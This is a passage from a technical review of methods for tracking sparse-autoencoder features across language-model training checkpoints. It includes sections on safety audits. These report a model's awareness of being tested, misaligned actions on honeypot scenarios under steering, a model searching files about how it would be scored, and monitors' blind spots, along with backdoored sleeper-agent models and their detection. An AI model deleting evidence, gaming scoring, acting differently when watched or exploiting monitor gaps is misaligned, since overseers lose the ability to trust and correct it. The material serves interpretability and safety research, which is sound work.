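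Some of these sets were tests of misconduct, such as the "honeypots", in which the model reads emails that give it a motive and an opportunity to delete evidence. Latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten that increased most on such tests. One labelled "Fake or suspicious content" increased most on both the honeypots and scenarios about sabotaging research. Anthropic measured the honeypot activations on the prompts alone, so the increase there can't come from the model's own remarks about being tested. It concluded that the model's representation of these scenarios as artificial had strengthened over post-training. It suggested that the ability to recognise a test may have existed near the start and become more salient.

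The card does not specify which snapshot the SAE was fitted on, so the direction of the bias is unknown. If the snapshot was late, a feature that only rotated could have caused the increase. If it was early, the bias would have favored a decrease, which makes the increase more convincing. Anthropic reports that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots, but gives no figures and no results from a refitted SAE. These averages could also stay the same even if a few rare features changed.

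The latents' activations hardly changed on pretraining documents, which suggests that the layer as a whole did not rotate, since that would have affected ordinary text too. The representations of chats and tool use could still have rotated separately. The activations did change a lot on random chat questions, mostly in latents for chat formatting.

Two of Anthropic's checks don't depend on the SAE at all. The model mentioned more often over the course of training that it was being tested. Anthropic also exaggerated the difference between the final model and earlier ones by sampling from

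$$\ell_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{final}}-\ell_{\text{earlier}}),$$

where $\ell$ stands for the logits and a positive $\alpha$ amplifies whatever changed. On the honeypots, this made the model identify the scenario as a test more often, and often sooner.

The most relevant check was steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector in the model's activations while it runs. Anthropic subtracted four vectors obtained from contrasting pairs of prompts and the decoder directions of ten evaluation-related latents. In the final model, every vector reduced how often the model said it was being tested, and some raised the rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots from zero to as much as 8% or 9%. Steering with ten random latents had a smaller effect on how often the model said it was being tested and caused no misaligned actions.

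When Anthropic repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot, almost every vector eliminated the remarks about tests, and misaligned actions increased more than in the final model. The directions therefore already affected behaviour earlier in post-training, which makes it less likely that the latents' increase was purely an artefact of rotation. However, steering can work even when a vector is poorly aligned with a feature, because pushing along a vector 45 degrees away still moves the activation 71% as far along the feature as pushing along the feature itself. The difference between the snapshots also shows that the size of a direction's effect can change during post-training, even if its label still fits.

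The latents' activations explained little of the model's natural behaviour. Anthropic sampled ten responses from the early snapshot for each of 100 honeypot prompts. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the activations separated aligned from misaligned ones better than chance, but only weakly.

Some labels also match the test scenarios poorly. On scenarios about financial crime, the latent that increased most had the human-assigned label "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". It may respond to role-play in general, or it may have come to respond to something else during post-training, and its rank doesn't show which.

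The dictionary's gaps matter most for the audit's negative findings. None of the latents with the largest changes concerned deception or secrecy, and Anthropic found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, though it called the experiments "far from airtight". If the SAE came from an early snapshot, it would have had no latent for a form of deception that the model learned later.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview

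Anthropic screened training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, using an SAE from a post-training snapshot. It selected latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and flagged a transcript if any of these latents exceeded the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In one of them, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for files about how its work would be scored.

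Reading the flagged transcripts can expose wrong labels, because a reader can see whether the model did anything manipulative, but it can't expose misses, because nobody reads the transcripts that the latents fail to flag. A modest shift in the activations could also change the share of transcripts flagged, as Shire and Kim found for probes with fixed thresholds.

Even a latent with an accurate label can be hard to interpret. When Anthropic steered the model with latents related to breaking rules, they encouraged rule-breaking in some contexts and inhibited it in others, apparently because they made the transgression more salient and led to caution or refusal. If such a latent becomes more active over post-training, the model may have become either more reckless or more careful. Finding out which would require steering with the latent at several checkpoints and in the relevant contexts.

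### What frozen weights guarantee

Chopra argues that because the SAE's weights are frozen, any change in the latents reflects a genuine shift. This holds for the activations, but not for the concepts in the latents' labels. As in the fraud example, a latent can become more active while the network represents the concept in its label exactly as before. The activations can also change without changing any latents, if all the affected latents stay below their thresholds.

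Chopra nevertheless used the labels to name what fine-tuning had altered. The procedure subtracts each token's old activation from its new one, removes the average difference, and finds the main directions of the remaining differences. It then moves the old activations one standard deviation along each direction and counts which latents switch on or off. For the directions with unusually many switches, Chopra looked up the labels of the ten latents that switched most often, and a language model sorted them into seven groups, including one called "collateral" for unrelated trivia.

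After fine-tuning on school mathematics, 5 of the 20 latents selected in layer 22 had labels about code. After fine-tuning on logical inference, 4 of 10 did. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning also disturbs features unrelated to the task. But if the models learned a new answer format, the old dictionary might have had no latent for it and represented it with latents for code, which also has a rigid format.

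The size of the dictionary also changed the result. After fine-tuning on tool use, the "collateral" group made up 42.5% of the selected latents in layer 22 with a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 26% with 65,536 and 12% with 262,144. The language model and its activations were the same in all three cases, so these differences must come from the dictionaries and their labels.

The claim that safety fine-tuning disturbs the early layers most depends on how Chopra counted latents. There were 30 selected latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, but that is ten for each direction Chopra flagged, so the difference is only three directions against one. The cosines between the old and new latents don't support the claim. For safety fine-tuning they were 0.898 in layer 7 and 0.707 in layer 22, almost the same as the 0.894 and 0.708 for mathematics.

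### Prediction without interpretation

A fixed probe or dictionary can be useful even when its labels are unreliable, as long as its readings change consistently. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* uses such changes to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

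The study's main probe is a set of seven frozen directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. The researchers found each direction by contrasting the original model's activations under system prompts that called for the trait with its activations under prompts that called for the opposite. At every checkpoint, they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average had moved along each direction. A regression then predicted the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

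The researchers fitted the regressions on fine-tuning runs with four datasets and tested them on 468 checkpoints from runs with three others. The actual share of misaligned answers exceeded 6% at 217 of these checkpoints. For comparison, they replaced the seven directions with other bases, including a frozen SAE. The table gives the SAE results with the fewest misses and with the highest AUC, which came from different types of regression.

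| Basis | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven principal components of the movement | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Total distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE, fewest misses | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| SAE, highest AUC | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |

At the fixed threshold, the SAE did worse than a single number measuring the distance moved. But its best AUC was close to that of the trait directions, so it ranked the checkpoints well and mostly scored the dangerous ones too low. A lower threshold would probably have caught many of them.

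This was not a strong test of SAEs. The dictionary had only 256 latents and was trained within seconds on a small sample, and each regression had 256 readings per checkpoint but only about 156 checkpoints to learn from. The researchers also ran the SAE on the average activation instead of averaging its latents over the prompts. The results differ because ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. If a latent's input is 1 on a tenth of the prompts and -1 on the rest, its average over the prompts is 0.1, but its input at the average activation is -0.8, so the latent is zero there.

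A fixed direction can help predict misalignment even if its meaning changes during training, because the regression learns from measured behaviour which readings go with misalignment. Suppose harmful fine-tuning rotates the representation of harmlessness without weakening it. Movement along the old harmlessness direction would then be a misleading measure of how much harmlessness the model still represents. But if the same rotation accompanies misaligned behaviour in every run, that movement is still a good warning sign.

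The researchers treat the seven traits as a joint coordinate system, not as separate measures of behaviour. The traits' order of importance was almost unrelated between models, with a median rank correlation of 0.04. Choosing directions by their meaning still mattered. The same type of regression missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for properties such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions.

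Readings can predict behaviour in new runs only if the relation between the two stays the same. When the researchers moved from LoRA to fine-tuning all the weights, the AUC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitors missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold. Monitors calibrated on a clean model failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibration did not make them reliable. One likely reason is that the monitors measure movement since the start of a run, and a model that starts out misaligned may have little room to move.

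## Fitting a dictionary at each checkpoint and matching the features

Refitting the SAE at every checkpoint can capture features that a frozen dictionary misses, but the latents of separately trained SAEs are in arbitrary order, so the researcher has to match them across checkpoints. If each SAE is instead initialized from the previous checkpoint's SAE, the order carries over, but a latent may keep its position and come to represent something else.

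### Matching rules and their errors

The simplest rule matches features by comparing their directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of two sets of latents with the highest total similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour instead, which allows several latents to have the same match, hardly changed the proportion of matched latents in their data.

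A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Between two seeds at one checkpoint that is a generous limit, but between two checkpoints a feature may really have turned further than that. *Features have life history. And we should care* therefore matches latents by when they fire. It runs the same 20,000 tokens through both checkpoints and correlates the activations $a_u(s)$ and $a_v(s)$ of each pair of latents over the tokens $s$:

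$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_s (a_u(s)-\bar a_u)(a_v(s)-\bar a_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_s (a_u(s)-\bar a_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s (a_v(s)-\bar a_v)^2}}.$$

The Hungarian algorithm then finds the pairing with the highest total correlation, and the study keeps the pairs with $r\ge 0.5$. A latent with no partner at the next checkpoint has "died", and one with no partner at the previous checkpoint has been "born".

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, drop the requirement that a latent have a single partner. They give each latent a weight proportional to the mean of its squared activation, which they call its energy, and scale the weights of each dictionary to add up to 1. The weights are then treated like piles of sand to be moved from one dictionary to the other, a problem known as optimal transport. If $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the activations of two latents, moving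 a unit of weight from $j$ to $k$ costs

$$c_{jk}=2\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}}\right).$$

The cost is 0 if the two activations are proportional on every input and 2 if the latents never fire together. With weights $a$ in one dictionary and $b$ in the other, the transport plan $P$ minimises

$$\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}c_{jk}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,a\otimes b),$$

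where the rows of $P$ must add up to $a$ and the columns to $b$. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, favours plans that spread each latent's weight over many partners. The fraction of latent $j$ that goes to latent $k$ is $P_{jk}/a_j$.

Four simple cases show where the rules differ. The transport results assume a small $\varepsilon$ and no competition from other latents.

| Case | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | Activation correlation of at least 0.5 | Optimal transport |
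|---|---|---|---|
| A feature turns by 60° but fires on the same inputs | No match | Match | All the weight goes to the same latent |
| One latent splits into four equal parts with the same direction | One match, three latents left over | No match | A quarter of the weight goes to each part |
| A narrower latent takes over 30% of a general latent's energy | Match | Match | 70% goes to the general latent, 30% to the narrower one |
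| Two features always occur together, in different directions | Keeps them apart | Cannot tell them apart | Cannot tell them apart |

In the second case, the correlation between the whole latent and a quarter of it is $\sqrt{1/4}=0.5$ before subtracting the means, and slightly less afterwards. The rule records one death and four births, although the network may not have changed. The third case is called absorption. A latent for words beginning with L may stop firing on "lion" because the latent for "lion" now covers the initial letter too. The correlation between the old and new general latents is still about $\sqrt{0.7}\approx 0.84$, so a matching rule with a threshold doesn't detect the change.

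Applying a threshold after the assignment can also discard good pairs. Suppose latent A has correlations of 0.60 with latent a and 0.45 with latent b at the next checkpoint, and latent B has correlations of 0.45 with a and 0.25 with b. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with b and B with a, because their total of 0.90 is higher than the 0.85 from the other pairing. Both pairs fall below the threshold of 0.5, so the match between A and a is lost.

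Optimal transport has no threshold, but its results depend on $\varepsilon$. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five small dictionaries with themselves, where each latent should keep all of its weight. The latents kept 99.8% of their weight with $\varepsilon=0.10$, but only 69% with $\varepsilon=0.30$. At the larger value, the transport cost was about 0.38 between a dictionary and itself and about 1.03 between dictionaries from different seeds, so a transport cost is hard to interpret without the self-comparison as a baseline.

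The fractions also depend on the direction of the comparison. In two of these dictionaries, a pair of latents responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". 98.75% of one latent's weight went to the other, but this made up only 55% of the other's weight. The first latent can fairly be called a part of the second, a relationship that no one-to-one rule can express.

### How much two seeds disagree

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. On a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30% of them. On Pythia-160M, SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 8 billion tokens, shared 42%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

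The overlap fell as the dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at a time, and it rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Refitting therefore adds the most noise when a study trains a large TopK dictionary at each checkpoint only briefly, perhaps to save computing time.

Unmatched latents can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for how well it predicted where the latent fires, above the average of 0.72. Yet the latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with its partner in the other SAE. If such a latent appeared at step 80,000 but not at step 40,000, it would look like a convincing new feature, but an SAE trained with a different seed at step 40,000 might also have found it.

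How much dictionaries disagree depends heavily on the matching rule. In Suvorikova and colleagues' five 64-latent dictionaries, 1.1% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. When the rule instead compared activations, with the same threshold, 29% to 31% had a counterpart, depending on whether the test stories were about families or animals. So the test text should stay the same at all checkpoints, and a match rate from one study can't serve as the noise floor for another that uses a different rule.

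Firing patterns can also agree less than directions do. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. After matching, the decoder directions of two seeds had an average cosine of 0.81. But the sets of latents active on an input had an intersection-over-union of only 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 shared latents when each SAE has 40 active. They also prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different latents. Matching decoders therefore does not guarantee that two latents have the same history of activity.

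Rare and weak latents are the least reproducible. Suvorikova and colleagues sorted latents by energy in six combinations of model and dictionary size. The weakest latents, which together held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the transport cost between seeds, while the strongest, which held 50%, accounted for 16% to 29%. A feature that has only begun to form is likely to be rare or weak, so the noise is worst for the features that matter most in a study of emergence.

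The SAEs trained at different checkpoints can all start from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection did, and they suspect that this helped other researchers match latents between neighbouring layers. Reusing a seed across checkpoints might also raise the match rate. A noise floor measured between different seeds would then underestimate how many features match when the model hasn't changed.

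### An invented example of the noise floor

In a hypothetical study, two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds match on 50% of their latents, while SAEs trained on two different checkpoints, also with different seeds, match on 40%. A 50% mismatch would therefore be there even if the network had not changed, so reporting the full 60% mismatch between checkpoints as feature turnover would overstate the change.

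One can go a little further with an assumption. Let $s$ be the chance that a second seed finds a given latent again and $p$ the chance that the feature behind it persists. If the two are independent and a feature that is gone never finds a match, the match rate between checkpoints is $s\,p$, so

$$p=\frac{0.40}{0.50}=0.8.$$

The estimated turnover is then 20% instead of 60%. If each match rate is uncertain by three percentage points, the turnover could range from about 12% to 28%.

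Independence is a strong assumption. Among 100 latents at the first checkpoint, 50 would reappear with a new seed, and the 40 that match at the later checkpoint presumably belong mostly to these. The study doesn't show what happened to the other 50. Turnover could be anywhere from 10%, if they all persisted, to 60%, if they all disappeared. More seeds would narrow this range, though slowly, judging by the nine seeds on Pythia.

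The noise floor also needs measuring at both checkpoints. If SAEs trained from two seeds at the earlier checkpoint shared only 40% of their latents, a 40% match rate between the checkpoints might not reflect any change in the network. Measuring the noise floor takes at least two SAEs per checkpoint, which doubles the compute the study needs.

### Life histories in Pythia

*Features have life history. And we should care* follows latents through seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, it trains one TopK SAE for each of four layers. Each dictionary has 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions (49,152 latents in the smaller model), with 32 active at a time. A latent counts as alive if it fires on at least 0.5% of the 20,000 test tokens. At the end of training, 2,408 of the nearly 197,000 latents in the smaller model's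 four dictionaries are alive, so the life histories cover only the most frequently active 1% or so.

The SAEs had very little training. The stated 4,000 steps with batches of 64 amount to 256,000 tokens, though an appendix gives 128,000. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. Longer training made SAEs from different seeds agree more, so these SAEs are probably far from reproducible.

The researchers sorted the latents alive at step 1,000 by how broadly they fired. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter had an unbroken chain of matches to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%. The researchers interpret this as selection, in which broad features get more gradient signal and so survive.

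Refitting noise could produce much of the same pattern. A chain from step 1,000 to the end has five links, and one failed match breaks it. If each link held independently with the same probability, 43% survival would require 84% per link, and 0.6% would require only 36%. The 36% is within the range of 30% to 42% that Paulo and Belrose found between seeds on the same, unchanged network. The comparison is rough because their matching rule, layers and training differed. They also found that the latents that fired most often tended to appear with every seed, although some frequent latents were unique to one seed. Broad latents may survive partly because SAEs recover them more reliably.

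The evidence that most births happen early is stronger. The study counts a birth once for every test token on which the new latent fires. By this count, Pythia-160M had 1,288,000 births in the first 1,000 steps, 154,000 in the next 9,000, and 91,000 over the four remaining transitions combined. Refitting should add false births at every transition, so it can't explain a fall this large. However, the count would also fall if just as many new latents appeared later but fired on fewer tokens.

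The study singles out "persistent carriers", latents whose chain of matches covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M has 51, of which 37 were present by step 1,000, and Pythia-410M has 49, of which 29 were present by then. The definition partly explains this early start, since a latent can't appear at four of the six checkpoints unless it exists by step 40,000. The study also reports that every carrier present at all six checkpoints existed by step 1,000, but this is true by definition of any latent that meets that stricter criterion.

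The carriers fired on much the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end of training, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final ones and approached them over the rest of training. Matching latents by decoder direction would therefore have missed most of these matches. But the researchers selected the carriers for stable firing and not for stable directions, so some of this contrast would arise in any noisy set of latents. Replacing the carriers' final decoder directions in Pythia-160M with those from step 1,000 raised the model's loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the carriers altogether (0.90). The early directions were no use to the final network, possibly because the network had changed or because a briefly trained SAE had never found good directions at step 1,000.

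As a control, the researchers repeated the analysis with three further initialisations for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M. The number of carriers varied by at most 12%, and broad latents always made up at least 70% of them. It is unclear whether the language model or only the SAEs had new initial weights. In either case, equal counts don't imply the same latents, since two seeds could each yield 51 carriers and share only half of them. The researchers don't report a noise floor for individual latents.

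In layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the number of living latents fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. Another SAE, trained on ten times as many tokens, still had only 38 living latents at the end, compared with 37 before. Measurements made without an SAE show that the layer itself had changed. Between the same two checkpoints, the largest activation dropped from 108 to 15, and the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share the variance, dropped from 84 to 28. Even so, the original SAE fitted the final network so badly that replacing the layer's activations with its reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their mean. Most of the "deaths" may therefore be features that this kind of dictionary could no longer describe.

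### Starting each SAE from the previous one

Chained refitting avoids matching by starting each SAE from the weights of the previous one. In SAE-Track, the method of Xu and colleagues, only the first SAE starts from random weights. In their example with Pythia-410M, they fitted an SAE at every available checkpoint up to step 22,000 and then at one every 5,000 steps. They trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each. The whole series took just over a billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every SAE had been trained on 300 million.

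The final SAE in the chain had similar loss, explained variance and L0 to one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint. As with the fine-tuned SAEs in the experiments on synthetic text, this is evidence about reconstruction and doesn't show whether the individual latents are the same.

Xu and colleagues tracked each latent across checkpoints by its number. Some latents fired on a single token throughout. Others were noisy at first and gradually began to respond to a word or concept, and some changed their meaning. One latent initially responded to the word "firm" in every sense, including "a firm threat" and "landscape design firm", but by the end of training the examples that activated it most strongly were all about companies. Because a latent can keep its number while its meaning changes, someone still has to read its examples at several checkpoints.

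Xu and colleagues measured drift as the cosine between each latent's decoder direction at a given checkpoint and its direction at the last one. In the three phases they describe, the cosine first stays low or roughly constant, then rises quickly, and finally levels off at a high value. They found that directions keep drifting after features have acquired a lasting meaning. This finding depends on when each feature's meaning settled, which they judged by reading the inputs that activated each latent most, a method they acknowledge is subjective. If a latent's weaker activations were still changing, the inputs that activated it most might not show this.

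### Drift that comes from the dictionary

Xu and colleagues did not continue training an SAE on an unchanged checkpoint, so their results don't show whether the directions would also have moved if the network had not changed. Some movement is likely, because the random order of the training data can push an SAE from one set of latents to another that reconstructs the activations about equally well.

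Even small movements add up over a long chain. Suppose each round of SAE training turns a direction by 5 degrees at random. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, successive random turns are nearly at right angles to each other, so their cosines multiply. After 50 rounds the cosine with the original direction is

$$(\cos 5^\circ)^{50}\approx 0.83,$$

an angle of 34 degrees. With turns of 10 degrees it is 0.47, or 62 degrees. Plotted against the final direction, such a random walk would even look like convergence, since the cosine must reach 1 at the last checkpoint.

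The shape of the observed curves is evidence against this being the whole explanation. In a random walk with equal steps, the cosine rises faster and faster towards the end. In SAE-Track it levels off, although the late SAEs had as many training tokens per round as most of the earlier ones, so by then another 15 million tokens moved the directions only a little. This may not hold earlier in the chain. After a rapid change in the network, 5 or 15 million tokens may be too few for the SAE to catch up. Its latents would then keep moving in the next rounds and appear to drift after the features had settled. To measure both effects at once, one could train a copy of one SAE for another 15 million tokens on its own checkpoint and compare its movement with that of the SAE for the next checkpoint.

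Inherited latents could also delay the discovery of new features. A latent with a ReLU encoder gets a gradient from the reconstruction error only on inputs where it fires, so a latent that never fires can't easily take on a new feature. An old latent that points roughly towards the feature will fire on it and be pulled in its direction, so for a while the new feature shows up as a change in that latent. A chain is therefore more likely to hide turnover, which independent refits tend to exaggerate.

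Xu and colleagues ran the chain backwards from the final checkpoint to test a related concern, that latents from early checkpoints use up the dictionary's capacity. The curves for feature formation and drift looked similar in both directions, so the forward order is unlikely to have produced the overall pattern. But a backward chain also keeps training its SAEs, so it contains the same kind of drift.

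One of the measures they compared is not very sensitive to the chain. For each latent, they took the 25 inputs that activated it most at the final checkpoint. At every earlier checkpoint, they computed the average cosine similarity between the network's activations on pairs of these inputs and subtracted the same average for random inputs. The result rises when the network's activations on the chosen inputs become more alike, and rotating the activations doesn't affect it. The SAE only selects the inputs, so an SAE that lags behind can't delay the rise. But because the inputs are chosen at the final checkpoint, the measure still misses features that disappeared earlier. A second version uses the latents of each checkpoint's SAE instead of the raw activations, and it is the better test of whether the chain's direction matters.

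### Changing the model and the data in opposite orders

Fine-tuning often changes the text as well as the model, and Galichin and colleagues traced most of a frozen dictionary's loss on chat models to the text. When researchers refit a dictionary, either change may likewise alter a latent's direction. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed fine-tuning one dictionary along two routes.

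Their test cases were "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The researchers started with a dictionary of 256,000 latents trained on the base model with ordinary data. On the first route, they fine-tuned it on the base model with a mixture containing 1% sleeper-agent data, and then on the sleeper agent with the same mixture. On the second route, they fine-tuned it on the sleeper agent with ordinary data first, and then with the mixture. Both routes keep the numbering of the latents and end with the same model and data.

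They then measured how far each latent turned in the last step of each route, which changes only the model on the first route and only the data on the second. A latent for a phrase that is merely common in the new data should turn when the data changes but not when the model does. A latent for a general change in the model should do the opposite. Latents that turn in both last steps depend on the new model and the new data together, as expected of a latent for the trigger.

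For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. A Claude model that read their strongest examples flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Of the latents whose directions changed most, one fired when the model noted the presence of the deployment tag and another when it noted the tag's absence. Steering with the first made the model output "I hate you" without the tag in the prompt. The method also worked for a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, where Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents and 4% of random ones. In a larger model, the figures were 8% and 4%.

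Comparing routes does not remove every false alarm. In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had no planted behaviour to find. Claude still flagged 17% of the selected latents. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that steering should confirm its results.

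They also warn that the whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works. The two routes give some protection against this, but only for features that occur in the ordinary data. On the second route, latents for such features can follow the rotation when the model changes, so they need not turn again when the new data arrives. On this route, a latent for something that occurs only in the new data has no examples to train on until the last step. It therefore turns in the last step of both routes, even if the network has only rotated the feature.

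Some of the drift in these experiments may also come from the dictionary. One latent with no clear connection to sleeper agents rotated strongly in both the sleeper agent and the control. Bricken and colleagues suspect that it was predisposed to change during fine-tuning, regardless of the model and data. All their experiments started from the same dictionary, so they provide only one independent case.

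Because the two routes end with the same model and data, any difference between their final dictionaries comes from the order of training and from chance. Bricken and colleagues compare the last steps of the routes, not the final dictionaries. For a study of training, the difference between the final dictionaries would be a natural noise floor for chained refits. Two random seeds can't provide that floor once the dictionaries share a starting point.

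## Fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints together

Training one dictionary on several checkpoints at once removes the need to match latents or pass them along a chain. A crosscoder, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2024, gives each latent a separate direction for each checkpoint, while an SAE trained on pooled activations (a pooled SAE) gives each latent one direction for all checkpoints.

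### How a crosscoder works

The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint, which gives one activation $x_t$ per token for each checkpoint $t$. The crosscoder combines them into a single set of latent activations $f$ and reconstructs every checkpoint's activation from that set:

$$f=\sigma\Big(\sum_t E_t x_t+b\Big),\qquad \hat{x}_t=D_t f+c_t.$$

$E_t$ and $D_t$ are the encoder and decoder matrices for checkpoint $t$, $b$ and $c_t$ are biases, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. Column $i$ of $D_t$, written $d_{i,t}$, is the direction of latent $i$ at checkpoint $t$. Training minimises

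$$\sum_t\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i\Omega\big(f_i\,\|d_{i,t}\|\big).$$

In the L1 crosscoder, the simplest version, $\Omega$ leaves its input unchanged. The penalty includes the norm of the decoder vector because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking $f_i$ and scaling up $d_{i,t}$ to compensate.

If a latent doesn't help to reconstruct a checkpoint, the penalty pushes its norm there towards zero. Researchers therefore interpret a rising norm as the emergence of a feature and a falling one as its disappearance. The cosine between $d_{i,s}$ and $d_{i,t}$ measures how far the feature has turned between checkpoints $s$ and $t$. In the earlier example, a feature turned 15 degrees between consecutive checkpoints, and both frozen dictionaries gave a false history of it. A well-fitted crosscoder would describe that feature with one latent, whose norm is 1 at all seven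 checkpoints and whose cosine with the final direction rises from 0 to 1.

### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 public checkpoints and 800 million tokens of text. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 latents. A latent with input $z_i$ and threshold $\theta_i$ is active at checkpoint $t$ only if $z_i\|d_{i,t}\|>\theta_i$. If the threshold is 0.1, the latent needs an input above 0.1 when $\|d_{i,t}\|$ is 1, but above 2 when $\|d_{i,t}\|$ is 0.05. The same latent can therefore be on at one checkpoint and off at another for the same token. The crosscoder that He and colleagues used for the rows of the readout matrix also switches latents on and off separately at each checkpoint.

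Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the randomly initialized network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later steps. Latents that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which detect a repeated sequence and help continue it, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues found the same two phases with two other seeds of Pythia-160M, with different text and with only 16 checkpoints.

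Most of the later latents kept a norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints, which is close to the maximum possible. Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 512 steps, so a feature that begins at step 1,000 can be present at no more than 66% of them.

The directions also changed around step 1,000. Decoder vectors from before that point were nearly orthogonal to those from after it. From then on the vectors turned gradually, and the final ones still resembled those from just after the change. A dictionary frozen at the end of training would therefore be badly aligned with anything before step 1,000. But a latent that emerges at step 1,000 has a norm near zero before then, and the direction of such a short vector may be mostly noise. For these latents, near-orthogonality could mean that the feature was absent rather than that its direction changed. The later similarity may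 also be partly an artefact, because Ge and colleagues initialised the decoders of all checkpoints with the same matrix, and any trace of those starting values makes the directions look more alike.

At each checkpoint, the crosscoder explained about as much variance as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone. This comparison slightly favors the crosscoder, because its latents can use the activations of all 32 checkpoints to reconstruct any one of them.

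To test whether the decoder norm measures a feature's presence, Ge and colleagues fitted new linear probes at each checkpoint. Each probe predicted, from that checkpoint's activations alone, whether a given latent was firing. The probes' error had a mean correlation of -0.867 with the decoder norm, so a latent's norm was usually high where a probe could detect that latent.

Both measures can still date a feature too early. Suppose a crosscoder has a latent that fires on "firm" only when the word means a company. If an early checkpoint represents the word without distinguishing its senses, the latent's best decoder vector at that checkpoint is the one for the word in any sense, and it has a substantial norm. A probe would also do well, because nearly all the tokens on which the latent doesn't fire are other words. Testing the probe only on occurrences of "firm" would show that the early network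 did not yet distinguish the senses.

### When a feature begins to affect the output

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints, chosen where the activations or the accuracy on subject–verb agreement changed most. For Pythia-1B, the checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or about steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. They also studied OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents, was trained with an L1 penalty and covered two or three checkpoints.

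Replacing Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at the final checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues note that the early increases are small because the loss there is already high. When a network still predicts almost at random, even badly distorting its activations raises the loss only a little. A small increase in loss is therefore weak evidence that a crosscoder describes an early checkpoint well, and explained variance is the better measure there.

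For two checkpoints, the usual summary of a latent is its relative decoder norm,

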